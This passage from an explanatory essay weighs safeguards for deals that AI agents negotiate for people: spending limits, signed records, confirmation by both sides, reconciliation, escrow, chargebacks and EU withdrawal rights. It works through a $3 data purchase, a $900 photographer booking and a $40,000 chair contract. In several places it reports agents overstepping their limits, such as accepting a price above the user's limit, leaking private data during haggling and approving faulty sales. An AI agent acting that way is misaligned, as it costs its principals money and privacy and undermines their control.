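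Every share of a company also has the same standard code, so 500 shares mean the same to both firms. "Six hours of photography" has no code, so software can match the words and miss a disagreement about setup time. A seller who fails to deliver shares on Tuesday can deliver identical ones on Wednesday and the buyer loses little, but a photographer who arrives late, on 15 June, is no use to Ana.

The last difference is volume. DTCC's depository settles about two million transactions a day, so a broker can pay staff to handle exceptions, and a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% will stand out. Ana may hire one photographer in ten years, so she can't learn from her own failure rate and won't build a reconciliation system. A platform with thousands of bookings could do both. It could also tell photographers to fix their software if their records often disagree with their customers'.

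### How long a fault stays hidden

A comparison is only as quick as its slowest record. For Ana's booking, the evidence would arrive at very different times:

| Fault | First outside evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has no booking | Ben's list of bookings | Within minutes |
| The travel charge is missing from Ana's record | Ben's record of the price | Within minutes |
| The agent used an old limit | Ana's history of limits | Within minutes |
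| The deposit went out twice | The bank's list of payments | Usually within a day |
| Ben doesn't turn up | The event itself | 14 June |
| The unedited files aren't included | Ana asks for them | Probably after 14 June |

A day's pause before the deal takes effect would be enough for the first four. The other two need some way to hold money back or recover it later.

### A pause before execution

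Reid and colleagues call the pause a *clearance period*, during which a principal can step in before a transaction clears. They make the operator of the shared environment, such as a marketplace, responsible for it, because a delay that only one agent observes doesn't bind the other. For high-value deals, they also suggest that the contract name an arbitrator, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period. They warn that people can't unwind such deals as fast as agents make them. Their analysis is for organisations and doesn't directly cover deals between the agents of two private people, but the mechanism would work on a consumer platform.

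If Ana has a clearance period, such as a day to cancel, and doesn't see the message, the deal goes ahead, whereas a deal she had to confirm would lapse. Clearance therefore loses fewer good deals to missed notifications, but it also lets through every bad deal that nobody looks at. It works best alongside reconciliation, because the software can compare the records during the clearance period and extend it if it finds an exception. Ana then has to act only when something looks wrong.

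The right to cancel needs to be part of the deal. If the agents have made a binding contract, a delay in the software doesn't give Ana the right to back out. The platform's rules should state that either person can cancel without penalty until a set time, and that no deposit is paid before then. Ben needs to see that the booking hasn't cleared. Reid and colleagues note that the other side of a deal starts acting on it, by shipping goods, setting aside stock or hiring subcontractors. If Ben has already booked an assistant, Ana's free cancellation costs him money.

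### Holding the money

*Escrow* covers faults that appear later. A neutral third party holds the buyer's money and releases it once the seller has met agreed conditions. Ana could pay the whole $900 into escrow, with $300 going to Ben after he works on 14 June and $600 when the finished pictures arrive. Ben can see that the money exists, and Ana gets it back if he doesn't come.

The weak point of escrow is the decision to release the money. In BazaarBench, buyers' agents inspected items and still confirmed sales in which the goods were missing or overstated. An escrow service that releases money when the buyer's agent approves would have paid those sellers. It should instead use a carrier's delivery record or ask the human buyer. Many buyers forget to reply, so escrow services often release the money if nobody complains within a few days, which again treats silence as approval.

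Escrow also enforces only the written conditions. If the booking is for finished pictures and Ben delivers them, he is entitled to the $900 even though Ana wanted the unedited files. A dishonest buyer can refuse to approve good work to get a discount, so somebody has to settle disputes. Criminals also set up fake escrow sites, and an agent that uses a link from the seller may send the money to one.

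### Getting the money back

If Ana paid by card, she can ask her bank for a *chargeback*, which reverses the payment. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Ana tells the bank that issued her card what went wrong.
2. The bank sends the dispute to Ben's bank, which takes the money back from him.
3. Ben accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as the signed booking.
4. If the banks still disagree, the card network decides.

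Duplicate charges and goods or services that never arrived are among the standard grounds for disputing a card payment. The card networks usually allow about 120 days, generally counted from the expected delivery date if something wasn't delivered, which helps a customer who paid a deposit months in advance. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act separately lets credit card holders dispute an error in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows it.

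A chargeback suits the double deposit because the bank's record proves the case, though a refund from Ben would be quicker and would spare him the fee that sellers usually pay for a dispute. It is a poor remedy for the missing files, because Ana's agent accepted the terms, Ben met them, and his evidence would show both. If she claims that the payment was unauthorised, the bank may answer that she gave the agent her card. Ordinary bank transfers and most cryptocurrency payments don't have chargebacks, so what she can recover depends partly on the payment method.

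### Changing one's mind under EU law

In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 generally lets a consumer who buys from a trader online or by phone withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. This helps a buyer who got exactly what the agents agreed on but doesn't want it, which escrow and chargebacks don't. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the conclusion of the contract for services. If the trader never told the consumer about the right, the period is extended by up to 12 months. The trader has to refund the price within 14 days of hearing about the withdrawal but can wait until the goods come back, and the consumer usually pays the return postage. Since June 2026, traders who make contracts through a website or app have also had to provide a withdrawal function there.

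The man in Project Deal whose agent bought him a second copy of his own snowboard could have used this right if he had bought it new from a European online shop. But he bought it from a colleague, and the directive covers only sales by traders to consumers, which excludes sales between private people and purchases by a company's agent. It also protects only the buyer, so Ben couldn't use it to cancel a booking his agent had made by mistake. EU rules require online marketplaces to tell buyers whether the seller has declared itself a trader, and Ana's agent should tell her this before she relies on a right she may not have.

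The directive has a long list of exceptions, several of which would affect an event:

- Goods that spoil quickly, such as cut flowers
- Goods made to the customer's specifications, such as printed invitations
- Catering, hotel rooms and leisure services for a specific date
- Services that the trader has fully performed, if the consumer agreed to an early start and acknowledged losing the right

Ben's booking may fall under the third exception, which protects traders who set capacity aside and may be unable to fill it again. That describes him well, but lawyers could argue about whether event photography is a leisure service. If Ana does have the right to withdraw and uses it after Ben has begun work at her request, she has to pay for the part he has done.

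So the right works best for ordinary goods that a shop can resell. It works less well for a service booked for a specific day, where discovering a problem late also does the most damage.

### What late checks cost

Every delay keeps somebody waiting for money or goods. The move to one-day settlement is a rare case where the effect of a delay can be measured. The clearing house requires its members to deposit money in case one of them fails before its trades settle. According to DTCC's review, these deposits averaged $12.8 billion in the three months before the move and $9.8 billion after it, so one less day of waiting freed about $3 billion. DTCC and the industry groups nevertheless advise against same-day settlement, which they think would require costly changes and add new risks. For Ben, a two-week wait for $900 might mean that he can't pay the assistant on time.

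False alarms take up staff time. Suppose 20 of a platform's 1,000 deals are bad in a way that the records could reveal. Its software catches 16 of them and also flags 5% of the 980 good ones, which is 49. Staff then get 65 alarms, of which only about a quarter are real, and may soon start to dismiss them, as people do with security warnings. Many false alarms have ordinary causes. A typical card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents turns Ana's $300 into $291 in Ben's account, and a payment made late on Friday may not appear until Monday. If the software accounts for fees and weekends and flags only 1% of good deals, staff get about 26 alarms, and more than half are real. Ignoring every difference under $10 would be simpler, but it would also miss a seller who adds $9 to each bill.

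When cancelling is easy, the other side bears the loss. Ben may have turned away a customer because of Ana's booking, and the florist may already have cut the roses. Agents could make this worse, since one can provisionally book five photographers in the time a person takes to call one, then cancel four in the last hour. A cancellation fee that rises as the date approaches would discourage this, as would a limit on overlapping bookings. Reid and colleagues also suggest reputation systems that show an agent's past conduct to others, but point out that these depend on lasting identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name.

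Refunds can't repair some kinds of harm. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has passed private data to another organisation, the sender can't undo it or control what the other side's agent does next. Ana can't make Ben forget that she was willing to pay $1,000, and Matt Robb couldn't take his address back from the buyer who had already come to his building. Escrow would return Ana's $900 if Ben failed to appear on 14 June, but she would still have no pictures of the event.

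## Which combination suits which deal?

Refunds can't repair every loss, so Ana needs safeguards that act early as well as late. None of the four covers every failure. The table shows what each can do at its best, assuming that fixed code checks the limits at the moment of acceptance, each side's software compares the signed record with its own version, both people approve the same page, and reconciliation includes the bank's records.

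| Failure | Limits | Signed record | Confirmation by both | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched terms | Misses: both prices may fit the budget | Prevents: different texts have different hashes | Catches only if a person notices the travel charge | Detects later: the two apps show different totals |
| Phantom agreement | Misses: there is no deal to check | Prevents: Ben's signature is missing | Prevents: no booking exists until both approve | Detects later: Ben's list has no booking |
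| Exceeded authority | Prevents: code rejects $900 against a limit of $800 | Misses: both sides can sign a price above the limit | Catches only if a person notices: Ana has to remember her new limit | Detects later: her app's history shows when she cut the limit |
| Unwanted deal | Misses: the deal is within the limits | Misses: both copies omit the unedited files | Catches only if a person notices that the files are missing | Misses: the records match |
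| Faulty execution | Misses: two $300 payments fit under $800 | Misses: it covers the terms, not the payment | Misses: the payment comes after the approval | Detects later: the bank lists two payments |
| Disclosure | Misses: code checks the price, not the messages | Misses: the leak isn't in the terms | Misses: the page doesn't show the chat | Misses: every record agrees |

### Gaps that remain

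A signed record prevents mismatched terms only when the two texts differ. Neither the record nor reconciliation would catch the disagreement over whether "six hours" includes setup, and Ana and Ben probably wouldn't either, because each sees the words they expect. Someone has to settle the meaning beforehand. Reid and colleagues would do this in the agreement that a marketplace's members sign, which would define terms such as "delivery" for all of them.

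Only confirmation can stop an unwanted deal before it binds, but it can also authorize a deal that exceeded the agent's limit. Suppose a user approves a $900 booking on Monday, having forgotten that she cut the agent's limit to $800 on Sunday. Her approval brings the booking within the agent's authority, though she may well not want it. The software should therefore check the limit first and show any conflict at the top of the confirmation page.

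Three of the safeguards do not catch faulty execution because they are applied only before the money is transferred. The exception is a limit set as a one-time payment permission.

None of the four reliably catches disclosure, because it happens during the haggling, before there is a deal to check. Preventing it requires changing what the agent holds or sends. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which the agent works with placeholders instead of real values such as a customer's date of birth. Separate software inserts the real values, and only in the fields that the recipient may receive. This design could have withheld Matt Robb's address until he approved a pickup. It works less well for Ana's budget, because her agent needs some number to bargain with. Reid and colleagues also suggest a separate working context for each counterparty, so that nothing the agent learns from one photographer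 reaches the next.

### How the safeguards depend on each other

Limits determine when the software asks a person. People who see many prompts start approving bad requests, so Ana is less likely to do so if code lets cheap, repeated purchases through and sends her only the rest. The signed record gives her something reliable to read. It also makes reconciliation possible, because without saved terms and a shared booking number the software could only compare two agents' recollections. The exceptions that reconciliation finds can show whether the limits are sensible. If most of a platform's faulty deals are just below the amount at which it asks people, it should lower that amount.

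Nearly every check misses a mistake in the principal's original instruction. Suppose Ana types 15 June instead of 14 June. Ben is free on the 15th, the price is within the limit, both forms give the same date, and the bank's record matches the apps. The confirmation page shows 15 June in both her request and the terms, and a prompt that lists only differences would be empty. Software could catch the mistake by comparing the booking with the event in her calendar, which she entered separately.

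The benefits of several checks also don't simply multiply, because the checks depend on the same instruction. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of faults together miss only 1%. But suppose one fault in five starts in the instruction and both checks take the instruction as correct. Together they then miss all the faults that start in the instruction and 1% of the rest, or 20.8% in total.

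### The figures for three deals

The right combination depends on how much a bad deal costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how long the deal can wait. The figures below are assumptions, so a company with records of its own failures should use those instead.

| Assumption | Data for $3 | Photographer for $900 | Chairs for $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad deal | 2% | 7.5%, not counting disclosure | 5% |
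| Average loss from a bad deal | $3 | $240 | $10,000 |
| Can the buyer undo it? | No | The payment, usually, but not a lost date | Partly, by withholding later payments |
| How long can it wait? | Seconds | Overnight | Two working days |
| Value of an hour of a reader's time | $20 | $20 | $60 |

### A $3 data purchase

The florist's pricing agent buys about 50 reports a week on wholesale flower prices, at $3 each, from a data service that also runs on software. It pays through x402, an open standard from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*, describe the exchange:

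1. The agent asks the service for a report.
2. The service answers with a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required", along with the price and where to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request.
4. The service checks the payment, settles it on a blockchain and returns the report.

The payment is in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. According to Reppel and colleagues, it settles in about 200 milliseconds, costs almost nothing, and can't be reversed. A card payment would give the florist time to dispute the charge, but the usual card fee on $3 is about 39 cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the same fees to argue that agents can't rely on cards for payments of a few cents. The seller pays the fee and would presumably add it to the price. Even if the florist got her money back for every bad report, the right to dispute would then be worth buying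 only if more than 13% of the reports were bad. At 2%, she is better off accepting the occasional loss.

Human approval isn't worthwhile either. The average loss is 6 cents per purchase, and the ten seconds the florist would spend glancing at a prompt are worth almost that much. She also couldn't tell from a prompt whether the prices in the report were right.

She therefore needs limits and reconciliation, but not confirmation. The signed payments can serve as the record. Suppose she allows $5 per report and $30 a day, from listed sellers only. The daily cap matters most, because an agent stuck in a loop can make hundreds of purchases that each look fine. She may have to enforce this cap in her own software. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the spending controls in Cloudflare's wallet for agents apply to single payments and not to sequences of payments.

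Every night, the software matches payments with reports received and pauses the agent if it has paid for something that never arrived. This check also catches double payments. Each x402 payment contains a one-time number that prevents it from being used twice, but an agent that loses its connection can still sign a second payment for the same report.

Setup takes perhaps 15 minutes and each weekly review about five, so the safeguards add about six seconds per purchase. The remaining losses average about $3 a week. A runaway agent could lose $30 before the nightly check, and a seller of convincing but wrong reports could take up to $210 before the weekly review.

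The loss from wrong data may be larger than the price of the data, though. If a wrong report makes the agent underquote a $600 order of roses by 10%, the florist loses $60. It is better to check the decision that uses the data. For example, code could refuse to send a quote if the wholesale price has moved more than 15% since the day before. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) similarly argues that when financial agents buy data and then trade on it, an auditor needs evidence from before and after the payment, as well as a record of the payment.

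### Ana's $900 photographer

Ana's booking has more ways to go wrong, and some of them leave her without pictures. The table gives an assumed chance and loss for each failure, then the average cost per booking with and without the safeguards.

| Failure | Chance | Loss | Average cost without safeguards | Average cost with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched terms | 2% | $150 | $3 | $1 |
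| Phantom agreement | 0.5% | $1,000 | $5 | About $0 |
| Exceeded authority | 1% | $100 | $1 | About $0 |
| Unwanted deal | 3% | $200 | $6 | $3 |
| Faulty execution | 1% | $300 | $3 | About $0 |
| Disclosure | 20% | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| Total | | | $28 | $14 |

The last column assumes that a third of mismatched terms use the same words with different meanings, so the record can't reveal the mismatch, and that Ana notices half of the unwanted deals.

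All four safeguards are worth using here, in a light form. Ana's agent can negotiate up to $1,000 but has no technical means of accepting a deal. Ben approves his quote first, and Ana has until noon on Monday to approve the same page. The platform then takes the deposit by card, so that she can dispute a double charge. The next day, it compares its records with the bank's list. Ana pays the balance when the pictures arrive.

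The added time is short:

- Two minutes for Ana to enter her conditions and her limit
- Two minutes for her to read the page
- One minute for Ben to check his calendar
- Half a minute on average for false alarms, if one booking in 20 needs ten minutes to sort out

That makes five and a half minutes, worth about $1.80. If Ben might turn away another customer in the meantime, an overnight wait costs him another $2.50 on average. The safeguards save $14 and cost a little over $4.

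Confirmation on its own costs slightly more than it saves here. Ana's reading saves $3 by catching unwanted deals, but it takes 67 cents of her time and the wait costs $2.50. Most of the cost of waiting disappears if the agents finish while she is still awake and she answers within the hour, so it would help if agents tried to settle terms before their principals went to bed.

Of the remaining $14, $10 comes from disclosure. Once Ana has these safeguards, a more discreet agent would help her more than another check on the booking.

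### A $40,000 supply contract

Ana's employer now needs 1,000 folding chairs at $40 each, in four deliveries of 250. A bad contract could leave it with chairs that don't fit the venue, or with a penalty clause that nobody discussed. The average loss without safeguards is 5% of $10,000, or $500. Suppose $400 of that comes from faults in the agents' deal and $100 from mistakes in the employer's own request, such as asking for the wrong number of chairs.

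The company can afford to use every safeguard in full. The agent negotiates up to a set limit but can't sign. Both companies sign one record that defines delivery and states who pays for damaged chairs. People on both sides approve it, and the accounts department runs a three-way match before it pays for each delivery. If the supplier stops delivering, the company won't have paid for the missing chairs.

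| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The purchasing manager reads the contract | 30 |
| The head of events checks the order against the seats needed | 15 |
| The supplier's sales manager reads and confirms | 20 |
| Staff count the chairs and match the invoice, four times | 40 |
| Total | 105 |

At $60 an hour, this costs $105, or about 0.25% of the contract. If the checks catch 85% of the faults in the agents' deal, $60 of the $400 remains.

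The head of events has a separate job from the purchasing manager. A second approver who compares the contract with the original request will miss a mistake in the request, so the head of events should start from the guest list. If that catches half of the mistakes in the request, it saves $50 for $15 of work and leaves a total average loss of $110.

A delay of two working days should matter little for chairs. If the supplier's price expires that evening, the company can ask for a longer quote or pay a small fee to hold it. It shouldn't skip the reading, because urgency is also a common sales tactic.

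### Should people approve small, fast trades?

Some builders of agent payment systems think human approval defeats the purpose of these trades. The documentation for Avalanche, a blockchain network, objects even to spending limits and pre-approved payment methods, because they need a human's authorisation, "defeating autonomous agent operation". On Base, another blockchain, the developer guide *pay for services with x402* describes the payment step with the words "No human approval needed". *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls approval an "impossible bottleneck" in networks where software agents pay each other constantly.

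The best argument for this view comes from history. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how attempts to introduce very small payments online have repeatedly failed. Online shops succeeded because customers could bundle purchases and make fewer decisions. Small payments still didn't catch on after cryptocurrencies cut the fees, which suggests that the obstacle was the effort of deciding whether to pay. An agent can decide quickly, and its user can set a policy once instead of approving each payment.

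The possible scale strengthens the argument. *Bajillion* (2026) aims to support payments as small as $0.000001, and 45 seconds of Ana's attention costs 250,000 times that. The paper also cites 81 million web requests per second for Cloudflare alone. If one in a thousand of those needed a 45-second approval, more than 3.6 million people would have to be reading prompts at all times.

On the other side, OpenAI presents the security check on every purchase as setting a new standard for payments by agents. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that the check also creates a record of the purchase that the user authorised. In the same article, Sherri Haymond of Mastercard says that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments".

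Reid and colleagues give the strongest reason for explicit approval. Once a deal crosses from one organisation to another, neither can reverse it alone, and remedies depend on cooperation, contracts or courts. The chance to intervene can pass before anyone looks at the deal, unless the designers have built in a stopping point. Reid and colleagues accept that such stopping points make a system slower and harder to scale.

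Much of this disagreement arises because the sources have different deals in mind. Reppel and colleagues give examples ranging from half a cent for classifying an image to 50 cents for a minute of computing. *Bajillion* leaves larger purchases, such as travel and groceries, to credit cards. Reid and colleagues ask for human review only of consequential actions, such as purchases above a set value. The arithmetic of the three cases supports both sides, since approval wastes money on the $3 report but costs almost nothing relative to the price of the chairs.

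They do disagree about purchases in between, where a standing policy might replace approval. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* assumes that users can write good policies, but in Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules let more overreaching actions through than people who reviewed each action for approval. That result is weaker evidence about policies that run without prompts, because most of the rules told the agent to ask first. For a booking like Ana's, approval seems the safer default for now.

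Avalanche's objection to spending limits is much weaker than its objection to approvals. Setting a limit takes a person's time only once, and it cuts the most the florist could lose in a day from everything in the wallet to $30. Someone also has to fund the wallet before an agent can use x402, and the amount they put in is itself a limit. Reppel and colleagues count the lack of chargebacks as an advantage. It is one for sellers, but buyers lose a way to get their money back, so the case for a limit is stronger for larger payments.

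### Who has to run the safeguards?

No single party can see or control enough of a deal to run all four.

| Who | What they can run | What they can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | The limits on what Ana's agent may accept, and her approval screen | Get Ben's signature or read his records |
| Marketplace | The shared record, both approvals, the comparison of records, and a clearance period | Cover deals made by email or payments made elsewhere |
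| Bank or card network | Limits on payments, an independent list of payments, and chargebacks | Judge whether the purchase is what Ana asked for, or stop a contract made before payment |
| Law | Rules on when a deal binds and who bears the loss | Catch a fault in time |

The partnership between Visa and OpenAI shows how companies divide this work. Visa says it enforces the limits and approval rules that users set. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), Visa also handles fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds. Wagman writes that OpenAI's wallet terms leave delivery and returns to the merchants. Each company has a clear job, but none has to check that the purchase matches what the user asked for.

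Wagman gives an example of the loss this omission can cause. An agent planning a family holiday for $5,000 books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts the airline agent's counteroffer, which leaves out checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, and no rule determines which of them bears it.

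She suggests settling this in advance, for instance by charging the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips. Shops and banks that had not adopted the chips had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. Under the same principle, a provider whose agent ignored Ana's $800 limit would pay the extra $100, and a marketplace that showed Ana and Ben different pages would cover the loss from the misunderstanding. Wagman doubts that the companies will write such rules themselves, since each would prefer that another company bear the loss.

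She also gives a reason not to leave every safeguard to the agent's provider. A provider that earned money from merchants would have a conflict of interest when setting the limits, writing the approval screen and checking its own agent's work. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch.

Acting alone, Ana can set limits, read the terms and check her bank statement, but she can't sign for Ben, look in his calendar or make his software wait for her answer. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish controls that an organisation can apply to its own agents from those that need a shared agreement or infrastructure. Where no shared framework exists, they advise treating unknown counterparties as untrusted and limiting how much is at stake with them.

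For a deal made by email, Ana can do part of the marketplace's job by hand. Her agent tells Ben's agent that it can't accept anything. When the agents have settled the terms, she writes to Ben herself with the date, the hours, the total including travel, and the files she expects, and asks him to reply if he agrees. This takes her about two minutes. They both get the same text and an answer from a person, and listing the files may remind her that she wanted the unedited ones.
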